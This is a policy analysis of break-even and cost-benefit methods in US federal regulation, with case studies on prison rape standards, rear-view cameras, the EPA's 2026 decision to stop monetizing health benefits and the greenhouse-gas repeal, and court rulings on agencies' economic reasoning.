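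Comparing security measures with each other would have been more useful. Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* compares several defenses against another hijacking like those of September 11. One option cuts the air marshal budget by 75%, to $300 million a year, and spends $13.5 million on extra barriers outside cockpits and $44 million on training and arming pilots. Together these cost less than a third of what the marshals alone had cost. All the measures address the same attack, so an analyst can rank them without knowing how likely it is. The analyst still has to estimate how well each one works, but engineers can test a barrier in a way that nobody can test a forecast of terrorist intentions.

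### Prison rape

Unlike terrorist attacks on planes, sexual abuse in US prisons is common enough for researchers to measure, although many victims never report it. The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 required national standards, and the Department of Justice issued them in 2012. They include rules on staffing, video monitoring, searches, training, medical care and outside audits.

The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) estimates the number of victims and the value of preventing each type of abuse. A survey on a single day misses prisoners who have already left, so the Department adjusted its figures to estimate the number of victims over 12 months in 2008. It also considered false reports and unreported cases. It valued the harm in two ways, one based on what people would pay to prevent the crime and the other on the compensation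 a victim might receive.

The Department knew the cost of the standards, the number of victims and the value of preventing one case, so the main unknown was how many cases the standards would prevent. It calculated separate break-even points for prisons, jails and juvenile facilities, using several estimates of how widespread abuse was.

A count of victims helps readers judge a break-even figure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a set of standards costs $100 million a year and preventing one assault is worth $250,000. The standards would have to prevent 400 assaults a year to break even. If 1,000 assaults happen each year, that is a 40% reduction, and a reader might well doubt that training and audits could achieve it. If 20,000 happen, the standards would have to prevent only 2% of them.

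According to the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress on major rules, the Department concluded from its break-even analysis that the costs were "amply justified". That conclusion slightly overstates what the arithmetic shows. A low break-even threshold makes success plausible, but the standards could still fail if prison staff ignored them or audits missed the worst facilities. The Department needed evidence that similar measures had worked in particular prisons, as well as a count of victims.

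Rape is also an assault on a person's dignity, which has no market price. The Department calculated the threshold from the benefits it could monetize and discussed the others separately. This is sensible because, if the standards seem likely to pass on the priced benefits alone, nobody has to put a dollar value on dignity, which would only strengthen the case. The argument works as long as a rule has no large unpriced costs, but the body scanner rule did have them.

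Researchers can also repeat the surveys after the standards take effect and see whether the number of victims has fallen by the required amount. Other changes in prisons might explain a fall, but comparing facilities that adopted the standards early with those that adopted them late would help separate the causes.

### Rear-view cameras

The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007 is named after a two-year-old boy whose father accidentally backed over him in the family's driveway. The Act led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to issue a rear visibility standard (Federal Register, 2014) that in practice requires a camera in nearly every new car.

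The harm was well documented. The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, reported that drivers backing up killed about 210 people a year and injured 15,000. Children under five accounted for 31% of the deaths. The Department expected rear-visibility technology to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had it.

Even so, the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, pointed out that the rule's costs exceeded its monetized benefits in all of NHTSA's estimates, by up to $315 million a year. InvestmentNews' *How much would you pay for a safer car?* (2014) reported a cost of $546 million to $620 million, and possibly as much as $924 million. GAO noted an offsetting saving of $10 to $13 per vehicle in avoided repairs.

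NHTSA went ahead with the rule because of benefits it had not monetized. Sunstein (2024) argues that the agency should have used break-even analysis to show that these benefits would justify the rule even at a lower bound. The American Action Forum refers to NHTSA's "break-even analysis", but it quotes a statement that the rule brings "unquantifiable benefits" by reducing a safety risk, which does not specify how large those benefits must be to justify the rule.

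The published figures allow a rough break-even estimate. Dividing the gap of $315 million a year by the 58 to 69 lives saved gives $4.6 million to $5.4 million per life, on top of the value NHTSA had already given each one. Suppose instead that the only unpriced benefit is avoiding the special loss when a small child dies. If children under five are 31% of the people saved, as they are of the people killed, the cameras save 18 to 21 of them a year. To close the gap, preventing each of those deaths would have to be worth an extra $15 million to $18 million. Adding the $9.1 million value of a statistical life that TSA borrowed from the Department of Transportation brings the total to about $24 million to $27 million per child.

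These figures are demanding, but readers can debate them. Economists can study what parents pay for safer car seats, or ask parents how much more they would pay to protect a child than to protect themselves. The driver is often the child's own parent, and counting that parent's lifelong grief and guilt would reduce the amount that the child's death alone has to account for. The $315 million gap is also the worst case, and a smaller gap would lower the threshold in proportion.

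Many manufacturers were already installing cameras because customers wanted them, which is the main reason NHTSA's cost estimate fell between the proposal and the final rule. NHTSA could have used the price that buyers paid for an optional camera as a comparable value for the convenience and peace of mind it brings. But this demand also weakens the case for a requirement. Sunstein finds it hard, on standard assumptions, to identify the market failure that the rule corrects. The people who still bought cars without cameras presumably valued them less than those who paid for them, unless they underestimated the danger or ignored the risk to other people's children.

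### When a threshold helped

The four rules differ mainly in what a reader could compare the threshold with:

| Rule | What the threshold measures | What a reader could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Border documents | Share of all US terrorism risk removed | Modeled losses, but no estimate of the rule's effect |
| Body scanners | Years between averted attacks | Four past plots, none of them at a US checkpoint |
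| Prison rape standards | Cases of abuse prevented | Surveys of how many prisoners are abused |
| Rear-view cameras | Extra value per life saved | Recorded deaths, and prices people pay for safety |

The break-even calculation was most informative for prisons, because the Department of Justice knew how much abuse there was to prevent. The base rate for cameras was equally good, and their effectiveness was estimated most directly, so the open question was how much the unpriced benefits were worth. NHTSA did not make use of this advantage and just asserted that those benefits were large enough. For border documents, the threshold was useful mainly as a warning, since one document check is unlikely to remove a tenth of the nation's terrorism risk. TSA's thresholds were the least informative, because readers did not know the rate of relevant attacks or how many of them the scanners would stop.

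Precise loss estimates did not make up for a missing base rate. TSA calculated the market value of five aircraft and the share of seats filled on each, and reported the results to a hundredth of a year. All of this precision came from estimating the size of the disaster, the part readers doubted least. LaTourrette and Willis more candidly acknowledged that their threshold was a target for the rule, not a forecast of its effect. They recommended that the Department of Homeland Security build evaluation into its programs from the start, and use simulations and expert judgment where it had no data.

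None of these agencies rejected or weakened its rule because the rule missed a break-even threshold, and there seems to be no well-known example of an agency that did. CBP dropped its stricter options because of their cost. TSA rejected routine pat-downs because they needed more staff and made passengers wait longer. NHTSA adopted its rule even though the monetized benefits fell short of the costs.

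One reason is that Congress had already made much of the decision. It had passed laws calling for better border documents, prison standards and rear visibility, and had urged TSA to find nonmetallic weapons. An agency in that position can adjust the details of a rule but can hardly conclude that the rule isn't worth having. Another reason is that agencies seldom publish a full analysis of a rule they have abandoned, so some drafts may have been dropped for failing the threshold before anyone outside the government saw them.

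## What agencies leave out, in new rules and in repeals

When an effect has no price, agencies can use break-even analysis or leave the effect out of their totals. Researchers have counted how often agencies leave such effects out in new rules, and other studies have checked whether agencies' forecasts of costs and benefits were accurate. When an agency repeals a rule, its benefits become forgone benefits, and an agency that opposes the rule has little reason to look for them.

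### How often agencies leave benefits out

In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, Sinden (2019), a law professor at Temple University, examined 45 analyses that the EPA prepared for major final rules between 2002 and 2015. In 36 of them (80%), the EPA left out, for lack of data, a category of benefits that the agency itself described as important, significant or substantial, or as potentially so. Many people consider the EPA's economic analysis the best in the government, so other agencies may well leave out more.

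The count does not show how large the missing benefits were. In a rule on power plants' cooling water intake, critics complained that the EPA had valued only about 2% of the fish it tried to count. That is a serious gap, but in other rules the missing category may have been minor. An agency also has a motive to call an omitted benefit "important", because that makes its rule look better.

The 80% figure also does not measure how often the omission affected the decision. If a rule's priced benefits are twice its costs, another benefit cannot change whether the rule passes a cost-benefit test, though it might justify a stricter version. Sinden concludes that agencies can rarely do the formal analysis the executive orders call for, and prefers standards based on health or on what is technically feasible. That conclusion is too strong when a rule's priced benefits exceed its costs on their own,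 but more persuasive when the missing benefit is the main reason for the rule.

When the EPA proposed stricter safety rules for plants that handle hazardous chemicals, it estimated costs of $76 million a year but did not quantify the benefits, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers. The agency said the frequency and severity of accidents are hard to predict. It could still have told readers that the proposal would break even by preventing one $760 million accident every ten years. An agency would probably also leave the benefits of an AI safeguard against rare disasters out of its totals.

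Other counts use different tests and reach very different figures:

| Who counted | Rules | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinden | 45 EPA analyses, 2002–2015 | Analyses that left out benefits the EPA called important | 36 (80%) |
| Masur and Posner | 106 major rules, 2010–2013 | Rules with fully quantified benefits and costs | 2 (2%) |
| OMB | 30 major rules, fiscal year 2023 | Rules without quantified costs or benefits | 11 (37%) |

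Masur and Posner's test is the strictest, since an agency fails if it mentions even one small effect without a number. They also note that regulators sometimes leave out costs, which Sinden did not count. OMB's test is much easier because an agency can pass with one partial estimate. In its annual reports to Congress, OMB adds up benefits and costs only for rules with dollar estimates of both, so readers can learn little from the totals about rules whose main effects are hard to measure.

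The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a more favorable review in 2014. It found that agencies' analyses of the largest rules from 2011 to 2013 generally contained the elements that OMB asks for, such as a discussion of alternatives and of costs and benefits. But an analysis can contain every required element and still omit the most important effect. None of these counts covers the rules and repeals of 2025 and 2026.

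### Whether past forecasts came true

The dollar values in an analysis are forecasts. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, compared cost forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on the environment or workplace safety, with later estimates. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later figure. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3.

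The economists found a more complicated explanation than regulators exaggerating costs. Forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the price of one filter, were too low about as often as they were too high. The larger errors were in the number of units, because regulators had misjudged what companies would have done without the rule or had assumed that every company would comply.

Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $100,000 filter, for a total of $100 million. If 300 of them already have one, the true cost is $70 million. The agency has also overestimated the reduction in pollution by the same proportion, so its estimate of benefits is too high. A forecast about AI could be wrong in the same way. An agency that expects a testing rule to delay 50 models, when it delays only 20, will overstate both the research the rule holds back and the harm it prevents.

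Rules that let companies choose how to comply, for example by trading pollution permits, were an exception. Regulators consistently overestimated the unit costs of these rules, partly because companies found unforeseen cheaper methods. This is some reason to doubt high estimates of what a flexible AI safeguard would cost, though companies can more easily find a cheaper way to run a test than make up a lost year of research.

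OMB made a broader comparison of 47 rules in 2005 and concluded that agencies overestimated benefits relative to costs more often than they underestimated them. Harrington reviewed a larger set of rules the next year and found that agencies tended to overestimate both benefits and costs, with little bias in the ratio between them. The different results show how much such findings depend on which rules are chosen and what counts as an accurate forecast.

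All these samples are small and not random. They include only rules that somebody later studied, and researchers are more likely to study rules with good data or a controversial history. Costs are also easier to check than benefits, because a company can report what it paid for a filter, but nobody can identify the people who would have died without it.

The health benefits of cleaner air are better supported than most forecast benefits. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, cite studies that found US life expectancy rose as levels of fine particles fell. Other things also lengthened lives in those decades, so the studies cannot confirm the forecast for any single rule. But they do test the main link in the forecasts, between less pollution and fewer deaths, against later outcomes. No comparable record exists for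 the benefits of future AI systems or for the prevention of AI catastrophes.

### Air-pollution benefits without a dollar value

On January 12, 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Hubbell and Krupnick of Resources for the Future point out that avoided deaths from these two pollutants have made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades. Hubbell also led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits.

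The EPA announced the change in its analysis of a rule on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, which mostly generate electricity. Nitrogen oxides help form both fine particles and ozone. In this document the EPA (2026) argues that its past estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". Its main reasons are:

- Researchers are uncertain about how pollution affects health and how to value the deaths it causes.
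- The agency often used an average dollar value per ton of pollution for the whole country, although a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert.
- As the air gets cleaner, more of the estimated benefits come from reducing pollution that is already below the national standards, where the agency considers the effects less certain.

The EPA says it will continue to report emissions in tons and return to dollar values when it has enough confidence in its models.

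Some of this criticism is reasonable. The EPA had no per-ton values for turbines when it proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2024, so it used the values for industrial boilers. It has also encouraged people to take its figures too literally. Hubbell and Krupnick quote a 2024 press release on fine particles in which the agency promised "as much as $77" in health benefits for every $1 spent. A reader could easily miss that this was the top of a range.

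But the EPA (2024) was more careful in its turbine analysis. It published two estimates of the health benefits, $195 million and $674 million, based on different health studies, and warned that they were not the ends of a range. It also tested values from power plants and from oil and gas equipment in place of the boiler values. This lowered the low estimate by up to 23% and raised the high one by up to 11%. Readers could therefore see that borrowing the values created less uncertainty than the choice of health study.

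The next table shows how much the health effects matter. Each figure is a present-value total for 2025 to 2032, and a minus sign means costs exceed benefits.

| Turbine rule | Net benefits from compliance costs and savings only | Net benefits with health and climate effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal (2% discount rate) | −$166 million | −$59 million or $340 million |
| 2026 final rule (3% discount rate) | $34 million to $87 million | No estimate |

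The omitted effects determine whether the 2024 proposal could pass. The right-hand column also subtracts the harm from extra ammonia and carbon dioxide. The rows are not directly comparable, because the final rule is much weaker. It tightens the limits for some turbines and loosens them for large, efficient ones that run less than 45% of the time. The looser limit lets their owners save fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides.

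By the EPA's estimates, the final rule could reduce or increase air pollution, depending on how many large turbines companies build. The rule cuts nitrogen oxides by about 765 tons in total by 2032 if companies build two of these turbines every five years, but adds about 220 tons if they build four. The EPA counted the fuel these turbines save over a 30-year life, but its emissions table stops in 2032, so it leaves out most of the extra pollution.

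A break-even calculation can fill part of the gap. At a 3% discount rate, the looser limit saves about $11,000 for each extra ton of nitrogen oxides over the 30 years, with tons discounted in the same way as dollars. The stricter limits cost about $6,500 per ton avoided on the same basis. Both parts of the rule are therefore worthwhile if a ton of nitrogen oxides does $8,000 of harm, but if it does $15,000 of harm, the looser limit costs society more than it saves. These rough figures assume the turbines run as the EPA expects and ignore the small effect on ammonia. But the agency had used per-ton values of this kind in 2024, and it could have told readers whether those values were above or below $11,000.

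Hubbell and Krupnick reply to the EPA that the agency's analyses have always included uncertainty. Its software produces a probability distribution for each health effect as well as a central estimate, and outside scientific panels have repeatedly approved the methods. The panels also concluded that the evidence supports a straight-line relationship between fine particles and deaths with no safe level, so reducing pollution below the national standard still saves lives. Some newer studies have found a steeper response at low levels.

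They also accuse the EPA of a double standard because it gave only six lines to the uncertainty in its cost estimates. That count slightly understates what the EPA disclosed, since other parts of the document discuss the limits of its turbine data, but the underlying criticism is right. The EPA could not calculate the cost of the cheaper controls that smaller turbines would probably use, so it substituted the cost of a more expensive technology. It acknowledged that the result was probably too high but still published it to three significant figures. For health effects, it treated the need to substitute values as a reason to give no figure.

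OMB's guidance requires the same standard for both sides, and the EPA had options between a precise dollar figure and none. It could have widened the range, or reported the number of deaths without assigning them a dollar value. Readers would learn far more from that than from tons of emissions. The EPA's one defense is that the turbine rule was too small to be economically significant, so the full requirements of Circular A-4 did not apply to it.

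That defense is not available for larger rules. In early 2026 the EPA also repealed its 2024 amendments to the limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, which the 2026 regulatory agenda lists as economically significant. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026) notes that the agency again chose not to monetize the harm to public health. In Trump's first term, the EPA had already left global climate benefits out of its main estimates for one power-plant rule and particle reductions out of its analysis of another. The Environmental Defense Fund and its allies have challenged the omission in the turbine rule, calling it unlawful.

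### The greenhouse-gas repeal

On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks. It also repealed the 2009 "endangerment finding" they were based on, in which it had concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. In its fact sheet, the EPA (2026) calls the repeal the largest deregulatory action in US history. President Trump said it would eliminate more than $1.3 trillion in regulatory costs.

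That figure covers savings through 2055, before subtracting the repeal's costs. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reported that the costs in the EPA's own analysis were larger than the savings. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) found several estimates of those costs, from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion. Drivers pay much of this because less efficient cars use more fuel.

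The EPA ran four scenarios at two discount rates, and GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) reports the resulting range. The table compares it with an estimate that includes climate damage and air pollution:

| Estimate | What it covers | Net benefit of the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 7% discount rate | All vehicles, without climate or health effects | $89 billion to $680 billion |
| EPA, 3% discount rate | All vehicles, without climate or health effects | −$180 billion to $920 billion |
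| Resources for the Future | Cars and other light vehicles only, with climate and air quality | −$700 billion or worse |

Even with climate effects left out, the analysis does not show whether the repeal saves money. At a 3% discount rate, the estimates span more than $1 trillion and include both losses and gains. The discount rate matters because buyers save on the price of a car immediately but pay for the extra fuel over many years. At 7%, those later fuel bills count for less, and every scenario shows a gain.

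The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* says that the 2024 and 2026 analyses all found net benefits from the *standards*, but warns that their methods are hard to compare. That description fits the scenario in which the repeal loses $180 billion, but not the rest of the EPA's range.

Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* reaches its result by changing two kinds of assumption. It adds the damage from higher emissions, which the EPA left out, and it disputes the EPA's decision to credit households with only about a quarter of the fuel savings they would have had under the standards. The paper puts the loss at no less than $700 billion through 2050, while a summary on the institute's project page gives more than $800 billion. Neither figure can be subtracted directly from the EPA's range, because the EPA also included trucks. The fuel correction doesn't depend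 on climate science, so it is relevant even to a reader who thinks climate damage can't be priced.

The EPA justifies leaving out climate damage partly by concluding that standards for new US vehicles do not materially affect the dangers it identified in 2009. This may be true of the effect on global temperature, but it does not show that the effect on net benefits is small, because a tiny share of a very large loss can still be hundreds of billions of dollars.

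A threshold would have helped here too. In the EPA's most favorable scenario, the omitted climate and health effects would have to reach $920 billion to cancel the gain. In the least favorable, the repeal's costs exceed its benefits even without those effects. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans' Health and Well-Being* puts the climate harm at up to $4.2 trillion. That is an advocacy group's upper figure, and it may rest on a different discount rate. If the true harm were a quarter of that, the repeal's costs would still exceed its benefits in all four scenarios. If it were a tenth, or $420 billion, the result would depend on the scenario. An agency might arrive at about a tenth by counting only damage inside the United States.

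None of these sums was likely to change the decision. The EPA based the repeal mainly on its view that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change. If that view is correct, the EPA would have to repeal the standards however large their net benefits. An agency in this position has less need for a favorable economic analysis, and could publish the omitted effects without weakening its legal argument.

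### OIRA's memorandum on deregulation

The White House had given agencies new guidance on repeals a few months earlier. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) reports that OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, signed Memorandum M-25-36 on October 21, 2025. It limits OIRA's review of most deregulatory actions to 28 days, down from the usual 90. The limit is 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful, and under the memorandum the agency should normally repeal such rules without asking for public comment.

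Less review makes omissions harder to catch. TSA published its break-even analysis of body scanners only because members of the public asked for one. If an agency repeals a rule without taking comments, nobody outside the government can point out a missing benefit until the decision is final.

The memorandum's approach to analysis is closer to the 2003 circular's than its critics might expect. OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* tells agencies not to rely on qualitative arguments alone when they can quantify. Its example is a rule on disposing of pesticides, where an agency can calculate the cost of disposal and compare it with the harm avoided. For a rule on printing the American flag on wine labels, a description would be enough, because the rule mostly concerns dignity. Deaths from air pollution are easier to quantify than dignity, so by this standard the EPA should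 have kept estimating them.

OIRA also suggests four considerations that agencies can use to support a repeal. Three concern benefits. The fourth compares deregulation to a decision not to enforce a rule, which is more a legal argument than an economic one.

*Liberty benefits* come from leaving people and companies free to make their own choices. OIRA wants agencies to quantify these where possible and describe them otherwise. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *An executive order to make freedom mandatory* welcomes this as recognition that decades of accumulated rules have held back innovation. Losing freedom does harm people, and Kenkel made a similar point about smokers. But OIRA does not mention the freedom that rules protect, such as the ability of a person with asthma to exercise outdoors, and an agency that counts liberty benefits in a repeal should count that freedom too.

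*Aggregated impacts* are benefits that several repeals produce together. In OIRA's example, deregulating energy makes electricity cheaper, which helps technology companies and leads to more "AI innovation" and better cryptocurrency. Consumers then gain from both in "a virtuous cycle". The White House has therefore already invited agencies to count future AI progress as a benefit of deregulation.

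The example is much weaker than the pesticide one. An agency that used it would have to estimate how much the repeal lowers the price of power, how much more computing AI developers buy as a result, and what they achieve only because of that extra computing. The memorandum does not call for evidence on any of these steps. It also leaves out the other effects of cheaper computing, including any risks from more capable AI. And if agencies credit each of ten energy repeals with the benefits of the whole group, the government will count the same innovation ten times.

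OIRA's remaining suggestion is the most useful. It points out that every rule rests on predictions, and that an agency has a powerful argument for repeal if experience shows that costs exceeded benefits. Harrington and his colleagues compared predictions with results for 28 rules, and agencies could do much more of this. But experience can also show that a rule worked better than expected, and the memorandum discusses only cases that favor repeal. The suggestion also doesn't help with rules that have not taken effect. The EPA repealed its 2024 vehicle standards, which were due to start with model year 2027, before anyone could compare the forecasts with results.

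The memorandum also quotes an older definition of a deregulatory action as one with "total costs less than zero". The Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda* objects that not every regulation has net costs, so repeal will not always save money. If an agency counts only companies' compliance spending and ignores forgone benefits, almost any repeal will appear to save money, including one that causes far more harm than it prevents.

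### The savings in the 2026 Regulatory Plan

The administration adds up its savings in much the same way. In OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), Mark Paoletta, then performing the duties of OIRA's administrator, claims $211.8 billion in savings for fiscal year 2025 and projects $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2026. The introduction does not mention forgone benefits. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reported that the plan targets 702 rules.

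The greenhouse-gas repeal took effect in fiscal year 2026. If OIRA counted it at the advertised $1.3 trillion, it makes up nearly seven-eighths of the projected savings. The EPA's own estimates of the repeal's net effect range from a gain of $920 billion to a loss of $180 billion. These estimates exclude climate and health effects. Replacing the gross figure with the net one would reduce the projected total to between about $20 billion and $1.1 trillion, before correcting any other rule.

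Even the number of repeals depends on the measure used. Patrick McLaughlin and Dariel Rozinsky compared several measures in an October 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McLaughlin & Rozinsky on When Regulatory Metrics Disagree* (2026). OIRA's official account for fiscal year 2025 lists 646 deregulatory actions and 5 significant regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. McLaughlin and Rozinsky used a language model to classify final rules from the administration's first 365 days, and checked its answers against quotations from the rules. They found 481 rules that reduced burdens and 671 that increased them.

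Among the largest rules, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted 25 completed deregulatory actions, 12 regulatory ones and 27 others, such as changes to farm payments. The three counts cover different periods and kinds of rules, so they can all be accurate. None shows whether the public gained or lost, because a single repeal can matter more than hundreds of minor changes.

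Farber published two criticisms of these repeals in November 2026. *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (Farber, 2026) calls the EPA's claim of huge savings "a house of cards" based more on spin than on economics. *Regulatory Blind Spots* (Farber, 2026) argues that agencies "seem blind to key benefits" of the rules they are repealing, and that this leads to bad decisions. In April, The Regulatory Review's *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) had similarly called the EPA's focus on costs lopsided.

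The evidence supports Farber on the $1.3 trillion, a gross figure presented as a net one. Some of the EPA's scenarios show large savings even after counting the extra fuel, so "house of cards" goes too far as a description of its whole analysis. But those scenarios still depend on leaving out climate damage and most of the fuel savings that households would have had.

His charge of blindness also needs qualifying, because agencies were leaving out important benefits long before 2025. Sinden's count covers rules from the Bush and Obama administrations. But in her sample, the EPA lacked the data to quantify those benefits. In 2026, it had its own earlier estimates and methods that outside panels had approved, and it stopped using them. Omissions like this deserve less benefit of the doubt because the agency could have avoided them.

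The administration's worry about false precision is a good reason to give wide ranges and to state how weak the evidence is. It would apply much more strongly to the benefits OIRA expects from AI innovation, which nobody has measured, than to deaths from fine particles, which scientists have studied for decades. Yet the EPA left out the effect on deaths while OIRA was encouraging agencies to include the benefits of AI innovation.

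## What courts demand in support of claimed benefits

Nobody can sue an agency just for ignoring Circular A-4. But people harmed by a rule, or by its repeal, can ask a federal court to strike it down because the agency reasoned badly, including about economics. In several well-known cases, the outcome depended on a number missing from the agency's analysis.

### The legal footing

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency has to examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. Its decision fails if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges are not supposed to substitute their own policy views for the agency's. They consider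 only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't supply a missing estimate in court.

Some statutes also require agencies to weigh economic effects. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, must consider whether many of its rules will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Other statutes bar agencies from considering costs. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider them when it sets national air quality standards. A gap in the economic analysis can therefore invalidate a rule under one statute but have no legal effect under another.

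In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether an agency could ignore costs when the statute did not mention them. Congress had told the EPA to regulate toxic pollutants from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA based that finding on health risks alone and left costs for a later stage. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the benefits of reducing the toxic pollutants that it could express in dollars were $4 million to $6 million a year.

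Five of the nine justices held that the EPA had to consider costs before deciding to regulate, but they did not require a formal analysis with a dollar value for every effect. They defined cost to include any disadvantage of a rule, not just compliance spending, so a delayed medical discovery could qualify. The dissenters thought it was enough that the EPA had weighed costs later, when it set the limits.

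The controls would also have reduced fine particles, which brought the total benefits given a dollar value to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. The Court did not decide whether the EPA could count the benefits from reducing fine particles. Even the low estimate of total benefits was nearly four times the costs, but the EPA lost because it had not relied on that comparison when it made its finding.

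### Leaving a benefit out

The circular can still influence judges as a statement of good practice. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited the 2003 text in a footnote for the principle that agencies should monetize effects whenever possible. The court based its decision on other grounds.

The Ninth Circuit reviewed fuel-economy standards for light trucks. NHTSA had tightened the 2011 standard until another dollar of cost would bring only a dollar of benefit, so leaving out any benefit made the standard weaker. The agency gave no value to lower carbon dioxide emissions because published estimates varied too widely. It insisted that this was different from valuing them at zero, but the court wrote, "We fail to see the difference."

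The judges pointed out that the range of estimates did not include zero. NHTSA's lawyer conceded that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon. Several commenters had recommended $50, and so had a National Academy of Sciences committee whose work NHTSA used elsewhere. NHTSA had also assigned dollar values to other uncertain effects, including noise, congestion and energy security.

The omitted benefit could have been large. At $50 per ton of carbon, or about 15 cents per gallon of gasoline, saving the 2.8 billion gallons that NHTSA expected from the model year 2011 trucks would bring about $420 million in climate benefits before discounting. NHTSA had estimated the standard's total net benefits for that model year at $461 million. At $3 per ton, the climate benefit would be only about $25 million. The judges ordered NHTSA to include a figure, without specifying one, and to reconsider the standard.

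As a fallback, NHTSA argued that counting carbon would also have required it to count the deaths caused by lighter trucks, and that the two effects would have balanced out. The court found no evidence for this. Marisam considered letting agencies presume that unpriced effects cancel out, but these judges would have required an agency relying on that presumption to show that the effects were of similar size.

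The judges were more lenient about uncertainty that NHTSA had explained. The agency's evidence suggested that trucks heavier than about 3,900 pounds could safely be made lighter, but to allow for statistical error it considered weight reductions only for trucks above 5,000 pounds. The court called this a close question and let NHTSA keep the 5,000-pound cutoff.

The ruling also left agencies free to choose a low value. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program records that in April 2020 NHTSA and the EPA counted only domestic climate damage in a joint vehicle rule, which reduced the savings from avoiding carbon emissions. Three months earlier, the Department of Energy had considered both global and domestic damage in its energy conservation standards.

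### When the data were available

In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule to help shareholders elect their own candidates to company boards. Investors who had held at least 3% of a company's voting power for three years could add candidates to the materials that the company sends to voters. The SEC predicted that the rule would improve boards and raise share values. Two business groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, struck the rule down. In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Ginsburg (2011) wrote for the court that the SEC's evidence on both costs and benefits was inadequate.

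Companies were likely to spend money campaigning against the shareholders' candidates. The US Chamber of Commerce reported that recent contests had cost $4 million to $14 million at larger companies and $800,000 to $3 million at smaller ones. The SEC replied that directors might choose not to fight, but it had no evidence that any ever had. It did not estimate the spending or claim that an estimate was impossible, and Ginsburg faulted it for being unwilling even to "hazard a guess".

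The SEC relied mainly on two studies for the benefits, and admitted that the long-term results of one were hard to interpret. It dismissed several studies that pointed the other way, including one that found that companies where dissident directors won seats did 19% to 40% worse than their peers over the next two years. The court held that this mixed evidence could not support the SEC's prediction, but did not decide which studies were right.

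The SEC had also used different baselines for costs and benefits. It attributed the cost of distracting managers to shareholders' existing rights under state law, but credited the rule with the benefits of the same contests. Cydney Posner (2011), writing for the law firm Cooley, describes a similar inconsistency. The SEC cited a study predicting contests at 15% of companies to show that the rule would help shareholders, then used a lower rate to estimate costs. The agency has to use the same number of contests for both estimates.

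The SEC lost again in 2023, over a rule that required companies to report their daily purchases of their own shares and explain why they made them. It worried that some executives used these buybacks to increase their bonuses. It said that it could not quantify many of the rule's effects, and invited the public to send data that would help. Business groups suggested three approaches:

- Use academic databases on executive pay to find how much of it depends on earnings per share, which buybacks can raise.
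- Repeat a British study, with US data, to count the bonuses that executives would not have earned without a buyback.
- Look at how investors reacted in countries that already required more frequent disclosure.

The SEC adopted its share-repurchase disclosure rule without considering any of the methods commenters had suggested for quantifying its effects. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Smith (2023), writing for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the challengers' broadest claim, that the SEC must quantify effects whenever it can. Congress told the SEC only to "consider" them, and other statutes show that Congress explicitly requires numbers when it wants them.

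But the SEC's only reason for using a qualitative analysis was that it could not quantify the effects, and the suggestions undermined that reason. The SEC objected that agencies do not have to commission their own studies, citing a 2021 Supreme Court decision in favor of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Smith replied that the FCC had asked for data and received nothing useful, while the SEC had ignored the data it requested and received.

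The SEC also contradicted itself by saying that the disclosures would help investors because they would contain valuable new information, but would cost companies little because they would not reveal much of value. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix its analysis. That December, the judges struck down the rule, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which brought the case.

### When nobody had the data

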